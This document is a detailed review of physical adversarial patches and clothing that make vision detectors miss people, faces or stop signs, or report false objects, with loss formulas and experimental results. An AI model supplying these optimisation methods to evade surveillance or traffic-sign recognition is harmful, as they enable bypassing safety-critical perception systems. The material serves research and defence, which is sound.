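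A feature can predict labels and still be less useful to models trained in other ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers, then used them to train models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise. For each training method, they divided the accuracy from the extracted features by the accuracy from the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

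Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that these features capture anything essential about a dog or a person. But that would matter little to an attacker whose target detectors all learned from labelled boxes, since those detectors could all have learned the same shortcut.

If detectors shared such features, a patch made for one should work on others. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) partly tests this. A patch optimised against YOLOv2 reduced AP for people to 49.49% on YOLOv4, compared with 90.85% for a plain blue patch. On Faster R-CNN, it reduced AP to 61.06%, compared with 87.68% for blue. But a patch optimised against Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on YOLOv2, where AP was 75.56%, compared with 76.94% for blue. Shared features could explain the first two results, but they don't explain on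 their own why transfer between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN works in only one direction.

### The patch may be evidence for something else

A detector might also miss a person because it sees something else. The arithmetic is simplest in a model that converts its raw class scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of "person" = e^(person score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

If a detector has only two classes and gives "person" a raw score of 3 and "teddy bear" a raw score of 0, softmax converts the person's score to a 95% share. If a patch raises "teddy bear" to 5 and leaves "person" at 3, the person's share falls to 12%, even though the evidence for a person is as strong as before. In a detector that scores each class independently, the same patch would leave the person's score at 95%.

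Tan and colleagues explain hiding attacks using the idea of energy. In an energy-based model, energy is a number that measures how well an image and a label fit together, with lower energy meaning a better fit. They say that a complicated patch raises the energy of other classes and thereby lowers that of "person". This wording is confusing, because by their own definition, lowering the energy of "person" should make a person easier to find. In practice, they minimise the detector's confidence in its "person" boxes, summed over all boxes above a threshold of 0.4.

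The evidence is a count of candidate boxes with and without a patch. On YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the patch sharply reduced the number of "person" boxes and increased the number for some other classes. The detectors also labelled individual patches as a teddy bear, an apple and a potted plant. YOLOv2 produced the teddy bear label, as it had for a patch by Thys and colleagues, which suggests that the substitute class isn't pure chance.

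The counts show that both changes happen together, but not that one causes the other. The loss includes only "person" boxes, so it doesn't reward detecting an apple, and the extra boxes could be a side effect. A count is also a crude measure of energy because it ignores how confident the detector is in each box above the threshold.

Tan and colleagues also present heatmaps of the image regions that most influence a model's decision. The patches altered between 61% and 68% of the heatmap area inside the person's box. But the heatmaps come from VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, not from the detectors under attack. They report no comparable figure for a plain patch, which would presumably alter the heatmap too.

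The results of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2 count against this as a general explanation. Their class-score patch, which tended to make the detector label people as other things, hid far fewer people than their objectness patch. The objectness patch lowers the detector's score for whether any object is present, which doesn't require a rival class.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches that push a classifier towards a chosen class wherever they appear. When they pasted in real photographs of that class instead, the classifier's average confidence in it was only 0.0024. They also collected patches that the classifier did not assign to the chosen class when tested alone, and many of these still worked inside a larger picture. Testing a patch on a blank background can therefore miss part of its effect.

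Classifiers can rely on odd evidence even when people can see it clearly. Casper and colleagues made patches to get a classifier to label a bee as a fly. Some of the patches contained coloured circles, so they tried pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. This changed the classifier's output from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

Rival classes could matter more in detectors like YOLOv10, which have no objectness score to attack. To test this, researchers could optimise a patch to lower the "person" score while penalising any rise in the other class scores. If the patch still hid people, the attack would not need to raise another class's score.

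## How much do texture and high frequencies explain?

Many optimised patches look like a jumble of coloured blotches and grain, and two popular explanations of why they work are based on this appearance. The first is that neural networks recognise objects mainly by texture, so the right texture can outweigh the shape of a person. The second is that networks are especially sensitive to high frequencies, the parts of an image that change over a few pixels. The explanations overlap, since fine texture consists largely of high frequencies. But a texture can also be coarse, like the blotches of camouflage, and a sharp outline contains high frequencies without being a texture.

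### Do networks recognise objects by texture?

The texture explanation goes back to an experiment on image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another using style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of a second. One picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

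The researchers showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

Training accounts for much of this. Local detail is often enough to label the photographs in ImageNet, the collection these networks learned from. Even a network that could only use squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and couldn't relate distant parts of an object, had the right label among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture stopped predicting the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time. Training the network on both repainted and ordinary photographs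 raised the mean AP of a Faster R-CNN built on it from 70.7% to 75.1%. This gain in ordinary accuracy doesn't show that the detector would resist patches better.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original reading. They point out that the repainted pictures carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

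Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up small contours and parts, which they call local shape. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

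| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the comparison is slightly uneven because, by their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The evidence that networks depend on local shape therefore looks stronger than the evidence that texture matters little. Networks trained on overhead images lost much more accuracy from smoothing, so texture may matter more for patches on vehicles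 filmed from the air.

Neither experiment attacked a detector. The blotches on a patch have small contours as well as texture, so a patch could exploit a network's reliance on either. Even if a network relied entirely on texture, not every texture would make it miss a person.

### Textures that hide people

An ordinary patch works best when it faces the camera. When the wearer turns, the camera captures only part of it. Covering a shirt with copies of the patch doesn't fully solve this, because the camera may capture the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next, a combination that wasn't tested during optimisation.

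In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained their pattern on these combinations. If a pattern has four columns, ABCD, cloth printed with copies of it reads ABCDABCD, and a camera might capture CDAB. At each training step, the program starts at a random column and wraps from the right edge to the left, so it trains on BCDA, CDAB and DABC as well as ABCD. It treats the rows in the same way. They call this toroidal cropping, because joining the opposite edges of a sheet makes a torus, or ring doughnut shape. Every crop has to lower the detector's scores, so the effect cannot depend on one complete picture in one place.

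In the full method, the program crops a grid of numbers, which a generator network turns into an image. The generator applies the same operations at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger image with the same properties throughout. The team printed the image on cloth and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. Three people wore the clothes and slowly turned in a circle in front of a camera.

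The clothes worked from all sides. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran Faster R-CNN on 192 frames from such videos, in which the clothes carried a texture optimised against that detector, and its AP was 0.23%. A version of Faster R-CNN trained to resist faint perturbations reached 99.01% on the same frames, so the people were still detectable.

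The cloth seems to be effective because it covers so much of the body. When Zheng and colleagues pasted textures of this kind onto people as ordinary patches, the detector's AP was 44.41%, compared with 33.89% for patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues. Requiring every crop of a texture to work apparently makes a patch of a given size less effective.

A busy texture over the whole body is not enough by itself to hide a person from a detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, dressed computer-rendered people in random textures and in optimised ones. Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) was 88.52% with the random texture and 0.03% with the optimised one. For FCOS, a single-stage detector, AP was 63.67% with the random texture and 0.05% with the optimised one. Optimised textures also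 reduced AP to at most 5.97% on all nine defended versions of Faster R-CNN they tested.

The tests include no ordinary clothes, so they don't show how much the random texture reduced detection. For Faster R-CNN, the reduction was at most about 11 points. It could be larger for FCOS, or FCOS may do worse on rendered people in general. In either case, the two textures covered the same clothes, and only the optimised one made the detectors miss nearly everyone. The effect also held for printed clothes. When two actors turned in front of a camera wearing clothes optimised against several versions of Faster R-CNN at once, the undefended detector missed them in about 96% of the frames.

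### Patterns made of flat colour

If adversarial patches needed fine texture to work, a pattern without any should fail. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses patterns that resemble the angular patches of splinter camouflage. The method scatters 256 points, called seeds, over a square and gives each one a colour from a fixed palette. Each pixel takes the colour of its nearest seed, which divides the square into flat cells known as a Voronoi diagram. The optimiser can move the seeds but cannot change their colours. It therefore controls 512 coordinates, whereas an unconstrained patch of the same 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable colour values.

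A rule that simply picked the nearest seed would give the optimiser no useful gradient, because a pixel's colour would stay the same until it suddenly switched. The researchers blend the colours slightly instead. Seed i contributes this share of a pixel's colour:

share of seed i = e^(−dᵢ/τ) / sum over all seeds k of e^(−dₖ/τ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to seed i, measured in widths of the pattern, and τ is 0.001. A pixel that is 0.100 from one seed and 0.105 from the next takes 99.3% of its colour from the nearer one. Only pixels almost equally far from their two nearest seeds blend visibly, so most edges stay sharp.

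The table compares random cells with optimised cells for five palettes. AP is again the strict kind that requires accurate boxes.

| Where the pattern appears | AP, random cells | AP, optimised cells |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch on people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Clothes of rendered people | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Clothes of rendered people, new backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |

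The patterns had little effect as square patches but roughly halved AP as clothes, provided the researchers had optimised them as clothes. Patterns from the square-patch experiment lowered AP by only 0.06 to 0.08 when rendered people wore them. The clothing patterns also transferred to other models. The researchers optimised them against YOLOv10b alone, yet they lowered AP by an average of about 0.37 across versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12.

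The random patterns are a good control because they have the same palette, the same number of cells and similarly sharp edges. The presence of sharp edges therefore can't explain the difference in performance. The positions of the edges can't explain it alone either, because repainting an optimised pattern in another palette left every edge in place but made the pattern perform about as poorly as random cells. Lightening just one colour, a dark green, raised AP by about 0.17.

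An attack evidently does not need fine texture inside its shapes. But sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so attacks made of flat cells may still depend on them. All these tests were digital.

### How an image splits into frequencies

Take a block of four pixels, with the values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The Haar wavelet, which Zhang, Chang and colleagues used to analyse patches, turns these four values into four others:

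overall level = (a + b + c + d) / 2

left-right detail = (b + d − a − c) / 2

top-bottom detail = (c + d − a − b) / 2

diagonal detail = (a + d − b − c) / 2

The last three values hold the finest detail, and with the overall level they are enough to recover the original pixels. Applying the same formulas to the overall levels of neighbouring blocks gives the detail at twice the size, and each repeat doubles the size again. The next table shows the results for three patterns and what happens when software shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels.

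| Pattern | Diagonal detail, 2 × 2 blocks | Diagonal detail, 4 × 4 blocks | At half size | At quarter size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mid-grey | 0 | 0 | Grey | Grey |
| Chessboard, one-pixel squares | 1 | 0 | Grey | Grey |
| Chessboard, two-pixel squares | 0 | 2 | Chessboard, one-pixel squares | Grey |

(The 2 does not mean stronger contrast. The formulas double the scale at each step.)

At half size, the finest chessboard is identical to a plain grey card, which is why distance matters so much for fine detail. The Fourier transform, the other common tool, describes the whole image as a sum of waves. The shortest wave a pixel grid can hold is one light pixel followed by one dark one, so a patch 300 pixels wide can hold up to 150 cycles from side to side. If the patch is only 60 pixels wide in the detector's input, at most 30 cycles can remain, and at twice the distance at most 15.

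Printing and photography also remove fine detail, because spreading ink and lens blur mix neighbouring points. The smoothness penalty discourages fine detail earlier, during optimisation. With the total-variation formula that Thys and colleagues used, a black-and-white chessboard of one-pixel squares has a penalty of about 1.41 per pixel, while one with ten-pixel squares and the same contrast has a penalty of only about 0.19. Optimising for strong contrast at a low penalty should therefore tend to produce larger blotches.

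Patches lose strength as they shrink. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, tested a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method on YOLOv3. Its success rate was 96.98% for people who took up more than 60% of the image height and 83.03% for those who took up less than 30%. In camera tests by Zheng and colleagues, the detector's AP rose from about 60% to 85% as people moved away from the camera, up to nine metres.

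But a distant patch loses medium-sized detail too, so these results don't isolate the effect of the highest frequencies. Distance is also not always a problem. When wearers faced towards or away from the camera, the clothes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised against several detectors hid them from the undefended detector in 99.22% of frames, averaged over distance.

### Containing fine detail is not the same as working through it

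There are three separate claims about high frequencies: that patches contain a lot of them, that software can find patches by looking for them, and that they make the object detector fail. Evidence for the first two is often presented as if it supported the third.

Patches contain more fine detail than ordinary images. Zhang, Chang and colleagues compared patches and textures optimised against Faster R-CNN with 16 random pieces of pedestrian photographs. The optimised patterns had much larger wavelet values at the five finest scales, in blocks from 2 to 32 pixels wide. Their contrast is therefore stronger at most scales, not just at high frequencies, and the patches matched ordinary photographs only at the sixth scale.

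Some defences use such differences to find patches. Local gradients smoothing, for example, suppresses regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. According to Zheng and colleagues, pixel-level smoothing is not enough to eliminate most current patches, because attackers already optimise for smoothness. The defence by Zhang, Chang and colleagues instead checks several scales at once and blurs any region where the wavelet values exceed a threshold.

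Earlier researchers had suggested that naturalistic patches escape defences because their high frequencies resemble those of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues checked this with frequency histograms, which show how much of each frequency a patch contains. They found little difference in high-frequency content among five kinds of patch, two of them naturalistic.

The patches did differ in Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a neural network's features to measure how far apart two sets of images are. By that measure, the non-naturalistic patches were close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were further away. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences struggle with naturalistic patches because the defences were trained on a different distribution of images. The textures that the method of Hu, Huang and colleagues produced against YOLOv2 were an exception, since they were also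 far from the other non-naturalistic patches despite looking nothing like a natural image.

These histograms are consistent with the wavelet results, because Zhang, Chang and colleagues compared patches with ordinary photographs, whereas the histograms compare different kinds of patch with each other. The histograms don't directly test why patches work, but they suggest that the amount of fine detail is a poor guide to a patch's strength. In the same benchmark, AP was 33.89% with the patches of Thys and colleagues and 73.48% with a naturalistic dog patch made by the method of Hu, Kung and colleagues.

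The poster from Wu and colleagues is clearer evidence, because it performed poorly upside down. Turning an image by 180 degrees shifts the waves that make it up but doesn't change the strength of any frequency, so the amount of fine detail can't explain why the poster did worse that way up.

The position of the waves therefore matters, and one earlier result on position does point to high frequencies. The patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained at a fixed spot usually failed when they moved it by one pixel. A one-pixel shift inverts a chessboard of one-pixel squares but moves a 100-pixel wave by only 1% of its length, so the patch probably relied on fine detail that had to line up with the detector's pixel grid. Their patch trained at random positions could not rely on that alignment and still usually succeeded. High frequencies may therefore matter much more for a digital patch in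 one fixed place than for one that has to work on a moving person.

In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues concentrate faint perturbations in an image's high frequencies, reasoning that neural networks depend on texture. On the COCO dataset, their attack cut the mean AP of Faster R-CNN from 50.98% to 0.38%. But they alter the pixels of each image directly, so the perturbations don't have to survive printing or a change in distance, and the paper explicitly excludes patches.

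### What happens when researchers filter a patch

Testing whether high frequencies cause the effect requires removing them and retesting the patch. Lei and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by saving a patch as a JPEG file, which discards some of the finest detail. On YOLOv3, the success rate of the patch made with Thys and colleagues' method fell from 91.18% to 83.55%. Most of the effect survived, since random noise scored 21.76% and the detector missed 17.83% of people even without a patch.

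The lost detail may not have caused even this small drop. The patch was 950 pixels wide and the input image only 612, so the patch always shrank before the detector processed it. Much of the detail that JPEG removed would have disappeared anyway, especially on small people. Yet the success rate fell most for small people, from 83.03% to 71.12%, and least for large ones, from 96.98% to 92.95%. JPEG also changes colours slightly, which might matter more than the lost detail. Or patches on small people may already have been close to failing, so that a slight change was enough to stop more of them from working.

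Lei and colleagues wanted their "frequency-guided" patch to rely on low frequencies, which survive shrinking. The name sometimes causes confusion because it suggests that the patch exploits high frequencies. During training, the program applies a Fourier transform to the patch, multiplies each frequency by a weight, and converts the result back into an image. The optimiser adjusts the weights along with the pixels.

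Applying the weights only in the first seven rounds of training raised the success rate for small people from 83.03% to 87.21% and hardly changed it for large ones. Applying them throughout training reduced the overall rate to 88.02%, compared with 91.18% for the ordinary method. The researchers think this suppressed too much of the patch's frequency content. They had also changed the smoothness penalty to compare each pixel with all eight neighbours, which may explain some of the improvement.

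Zhang, Chang and colleagues filtered the whole camera image instead of the patch, using the videos of people in printed clothes whose patterns were not designed to resist any filter. One filter, FD-JPEG, is a form of compression designed to remove faint perturbations. If the textured clothes had worked through very fine detail, FD-JPEG should have helped the detector, but AP was 0.23% without it and 0.19% with it. Their own defence, which blurs regions with large wavelet values, raised AP to 85.94%.

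The size of the colour blocks probably explains this. Zhang, Chang and colleagues note that patches and textures form larger blocks of colour, which filters for fine noise are unlikely to remove. A wide enough blur can flatten these blocks. If so, the texture depends on detail that is small compared with a person but much coarser than single pixels.

The results differed for a second set of clothes, which had a four-colour camouflage pattern. AP was 5.94% without a filter, 18.81% with FD-JPEG and 18.95% with the wavelet defence. Local gradients smoothing raised it to 98.83%, though it had left AP at 0.44% for the textured clothes. No single band of frequencies seems to explain both patterns. Local gradients smoothing also isn't a pure frequency filter, since it suppresses whole regions and not just the detail in them.

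None of these experiments removes one frequency band after another from the same patch, with a plain grey patch for comparison. Nor does any test whether a patch still works with only its high frequencies.

However, Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested whether a patch needs strong high frequencies. Their defence looks for wavelet values above 0.17 at the finest scale, so they restricted the patch's pixel values to between 0.415 and 0.585, a narrow band around mid-grey. The largest possible diagonal detail, produced by a chessboard of the two extremes, is then (0.585 + 0.585 − 0.415 − 0.415) / 2 = 0.17, which just reaches the threshold. The limit also works at coarser scales, because the threshold and the largest possible value both double at each step. The optimised patches had less detail than ordinary pieces of photographs.

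| Test on Faster R-CNN | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| No patch | 96.34 |
| Full-contrast patch, blurred by the defence | 83.75 |
| Low-contrast patch, which evades the defence | 58.78 |
| Full-contrast patch, no defence | 36.99 |

The blurred patch covers the same part of the body as a plain patch would, so it can be used in place of one. Covering the body therefore accounts for at most roughly 13 points of the drop in AP, and the low-contrast pattern lowers AP by a further 25. Full contrast makes the patch considerably stronger, but a pattern with less fine detail than an ordinary photograph can still hide people from this detector.

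## Does an optimised patch come to look like something?

An optimised patch can come to resemble something even though the usual hiding loss doesn't reward recognisable content. The clearest case comes from face detectors, which look for only one kind of object. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, first posted in 2019, Yang, Wei and colleagues optimised patches only to make a detector miss real faces, and the patches came to look like faces.

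### Patches that turned into faces

The researchers trained their detector on WIDER FACE, which has 32,203 photographs and 393,703 labelled faces. They then kept the detector fixed and optimised a square patch at the top of each face, roughly on the forehead, with sides about half as long as those of the box around the face. They counted a face as missed if its score fell below 0.99, a threshold that excludes nearly all false boxes.

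The researchers started the patch from random noise, from three photographs of faces, and from seven other pictures. After 100 passes through the training data, all the patches resembled faces. They also did so when the researchers moved or shrank the patch, used deeper networks, trained on either half of the data, or attacked SSD, RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN. The evidence for the likeness is the researchers' own judgement and the fact that the detectors classified the patches as faces. The paper describes no test with other viewers.

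The table gives results for the "easy" photographs in the collection. The unoptimised patches serve as controls.

| Patch on each face | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 73.4 |
| Random noise | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| Photograph of an object (four tested) | 98.9–99.1 | 51.8–55.2 |
| Photograph of a face (three tested) | 51.8–98.4 | 30.2–39.5 |
| Optimised, starting from noise | 2.7 | 2.7 |
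| Optimised, starting from an object | 0.2–10.2 | 0.1–5.0 |
| Optimised, starting from a face | 0.0–0.1 | 0.0–0.1 |

With the patch optimised from noise, the detector found 2.7% of the real faces, and fewer than 3% of the boxes it reported were correct. It gave the patches higher scores than the faces they were stuck to.

In Yang and colleagues' results, pasting an ordinary photograph of a face onto a real one lowers the detector's recall by 34 to 43 points, although they say it does not fool the detector. Noise lowers recall by about 19 points, and a picture of a parachute, lemon, bottle or banana by 18 to 22, much as the plain controls did on person detectors. Some of these misses may reflect small drops in score, because a face that scores 0.98 already counts as missed. But the same threshold applies to every patch, so the content of the picture evidently matters here.

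The pasted face can have this effect even when the detector doesn't report it as a face. With one of the three photographs, precision stayed at 98.4%, so the detector rarely reported the pasted face, but recall still fell to 38.3%.

### How the choice of boxes produces the likeness

The method, called Patch-IoU, is named after intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The optimiser maximises this quantity:

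L = −(1/N) · Σ log(Sᵢ)

Sᵢ is the face score of box i, and N is the number of boxes that overlap a real face by more than 0.6, which are the only ones included in the sum. A box with a score of 0.99 contributes 0.01 to the sum, and one with 0.01 contributes 4.6, so maximising L lowers the scores.

The patch's sides are half as long as the face's, so a box drawn tightly around the patch covers a quarter of the face's area, and the overlap of 0.25 is too low to qualify. The detector can therefore report the patch as a face without any penalty to the optimiser.

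This explains why the loss allows a face to appear, but not why a face is useful. Yang and colleagues point out that a face detector proposes many boxes, so the patch has to lower as many scores as possible. The detector's training suggests a more specific reason. During training, a box counted as a face if its overlap with a real one was above 0.6, and as background if the overlap was below 0.4. A large box containing a much smaller face was therefore labelled background. A face-like patch on a forehead recreates that situation and may be evidence that the box around the whole head is the wrong size. This would also explain why a pasted face does more harm than a pasted lemon, but the paper doesn't test it.

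Detecting false faces elsewhere in an image doesn't necessarily stop a detector from finding the real ones. Okano, Ito and colleagues tried Lee and Kolter's attack on another face detector, with the patch at a random position (*Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, 2024). The detector produced 38,235 false boxes but still found 2,967 of the 3,000 real faces.

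Okano and colleagues' own attack fills the background with copies of a patch and concentrates on boxes that overlap a face by 0.3 to 0.6. It reduced the number of faces found to 1,967. They say that the loss raises the scores of these boxes so that the detector puts the face in the wrong place. But there were only 7 false boxes, so nearly all the missing faces went undetected rather than being put in the wrong place. Their explanation also conflicts with their printed formula, which would lower those scores when minimised.

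### Hiding faces without looking like one

Someone who wants to hide every face in a picture gains little from a patch that the detector reports as a face. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the loss to Patch-Score, which includes every box with a score above 0.5, wherever it is. If the detector starts to report the patch as a face, the patch's own box enters the loss and the optimiser lowers that score too.

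Patch-Score also includes many boxes that have little to do with the real faces or the patch. Patch-Score-Focal reduces their influence by weighting each box by the square of its score, so a box scoring 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one scoring 0.6 gets 0.36. Patch-Combination instead requires each box to overlap either a real face or the patch by more than 0.3.

| Loss | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
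|---|---|---|
| Patch-IoU | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Patch-Score | 98.5 | 25.5 |
| Patch-Score-Focal | 98.4 | 23.1 |
| Patch-Combination | 98.2 | 20.6 |

According to the paper, the patches made with the new losses don't look like faces to people or to the detector. It also calls them "equally successful", which is true only if false boxes count against the attack. Patch-IoU is clearly better at hiding real faces. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of looking like a face, because Patch-IoU keeps lowering the scores of boxes near a face however low they already are, while the other losses ignore any box scoring below 0.5.

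Even so, all three new patches hide more faces than any of the pasted photographs. A patch can evidently hide a face without resembling one, although it has to be large enough. Shrinking the Patch-Combination patch to 90% of its size raised recall from 20.6% to 35.4%, and shrinking it to 60% raised recall to 62.5%. Position also matters. Recall was 14.8% when the patch was in the middle of the face and 39.0% when it was at the bottom.

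The same reasoning helps explain why patches against person detectors don't usually turn into people. The method of Thys and colleagues lowers the highest objectness score in the image, so a patch that registered as a person, or as any other object, would soon become the optimiser's next target. Some likeness is still possible, as in the patch that resembles Seurat's painting of a riverside crowd.

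### When the patch has to show a particular class

*AdvSerial* (2026) divides patches into two kinds. Some cause false detections by attracting the detector with distinctive patterns, and others weaken its response to a person's features. The Patch-IoU faces did both. An appearing attack needs only a false detection of the right class.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, minimised this loss for the box at the patch's position:

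loss = (1 − objectness) + β · Σ over classes j of (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the detector's score for class j, and yⱼ is the score the attacker wants, such as 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for everything else. β sets the weight of the class scores. If a blank card scores 0 for objectness and for every class, its loss is 1 + β. A card that scores 0.9 for objectness, 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class has a loss of 0.1 + 0.04β. The pattern has to supply evidence for both an object and its class, unlike in a hiding attack, which succeeds if the detector finds nothing.

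A similar class term can produce a recognisable picture without giving the optimiser one to copy. For some of their hiding stickers, Zhao and colleagues added a term that rewards a high detector score for a chosen class. Their example, made for the class "clock", contains a visible clock.

Distance also affects the two kinds of attack differently. The appearing attack, a 60-centimetre poster that started as random noise, was detected as a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and generally weakened with distance. Stickers that hid a real stop sign worked in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and in 89% at 20 to 25 metres. Zhao and colleagues explain that distance blurs the features an appearing attack has to show, but helps a hiding attack by making the real sign harder to detect.

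In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) split the appearing attack into two steps. The optimiser first raises a box's objectness to 0.2, then concentrates on the score for "stop sign". Their version of YOLOv2 keeps a box if the product of the two scores is above 0.1, so with an objectness of 0.2, a class score just over 0.5 is enough. When they put several copies of the sticker on a wall and a cupboard, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They hid real signs in about 85% of frames indoors, but had spent much less time on the appearing attack.

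A patch optimised to resemble a class to one detector does not always transfer well to others. Zheng and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' method to make a patch that YOLOv2 would report as a person, then pasted it into photographs without people. They counted each patch as a person to be found, so a higher AP means a stronger attack. AP was 35.43% on YOLOv2, 23.36% on YOLOv3, 10.59% on Faster R-CNN and 1.78% on Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector. They report no control with a photograph of a real person, so it's hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from the pattern and how much from the patch's small size, 30 to 80 pixels across.

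In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), attacks that created false products or changed one product into another had success rates that were low overall but varied greatly with the target class.

An appearing attack can still have an advantage in a complete system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested four commercial car models and found that three kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had been in view for one to three seconds, and cleared it only once the car had passed the sign's position. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack may need to work only briefly. An appearing attack that fools the detector half the time can therefore succeed every time, even though a hiding attack with the same success rate against the detector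 can fail completely.

### Toasters and barber poles

Targeted attacks on image classifiers also need evidence for a named class. Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker by maximising the average log-probability of "toaster". They think such stickers work because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. The sticker contains whatever features make "toaster" most prominent to the network.

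Although the sticker has some toaster-like features, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says that it does not look like a real object. It still outperformed a photograph of a toaster, so a pattern's resemblance to an object in people's eyes is a poor guide to how strongly it will push a network towards that label.

Casper and colleagues optimised the internal values of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which made the features in their patches easier to recognise. Patches designed to produce the label "barbershop" contained stripes like those on a barber's pole. A person can recognise the stripes without seeing a barbershop, so a patch can resemble one feature of a class without resembling the whole object. But the generator tends to produce natural-looking shapes, so this likeness doesn't come from the attack loss alone.

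These patches fooled the classifier more effectively than patches optimised pixel by pixel, but the comparison includes only patches that the classifier did not recognise as the target class on their own. This may have excluded some of the strongest pixel patches, since a patch like the toaster sticker can contain obvious features of its target.

### Is the likeness what makes the patch work?

Yang and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that looking like a face contributes to a patch's effect. Face-like patches optimised against SSD and RetinaNet lowered the recall of their original detector to 29.9% and 28.7%. The best unoptimised face photograph had lowered it to 30.2%. Much of the transferred effect could therefore come from the patches' resemblance to a face, which needs no optimisation. A patch made against Faster R-CNN lowered recall to 3.8%, but that version of Faster R-CNN used the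 original detector as its first stage, so this was hardly a test on an unfamiliar model.

Cutting up a patch gives contrary evidence. When the researchers removed a third of the patch optimised from noise, recall rose from 2.7% to between 11.9% and 24.1%, depending on which third they removed. In the 24.1% case, precision recovered to 88.1%, so the detector seldom reported the remaining piece as a face, but it still missed most of the real faces. The patch could therefore lose most of its resemblance to a face, at least to the detector, and keep much of its ability to hide real ones.

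People can also see something in a patch that differs from the evidence a network uses. Casper and colleagues made one patch to produce the label "pufferfish", but it clearly depicts a crane. The classifier also labelled it a crane when it filled the whole image. On closer inspection, the crane has some of a pufferfish's colours and patterning. The researchers suggest that shrinking the patch to fit into another picture makes the bird's fine details fade and the pufferfish features more prominent. They add that such features are much easier to find if one already knows which class to look for.

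## How is a patch made to look natural, and what does that cost?

Optimising the attack loss alone rarely produces a recognisable picture, so an attacker who wants a patch to pass for an ordinary print has to constrain the search. Researchers do this by penalising departures from a chosen picture, by searching among images a generative adversarial network can produce, or by searching with a diffusion model. These methods keep the basic procedure of Thys and colleagues but change which patches the optimiser can reach.

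### Staying close to a chosen picture

Zhou and colleagues add one term to the usual loss:

L = 0.01 · L_nps + 2.5 · L_tv + λ · L_css + L_obj

L_css = average over transformations t of ‖t(p) − t(s)‖²

Here p is the patch and s is the picture it should resemble. The program rotates, flips or crops both in the same way, then adds up the squared differences between their pixels. The weight λ sets how much resemblance counts relative to hiding people.

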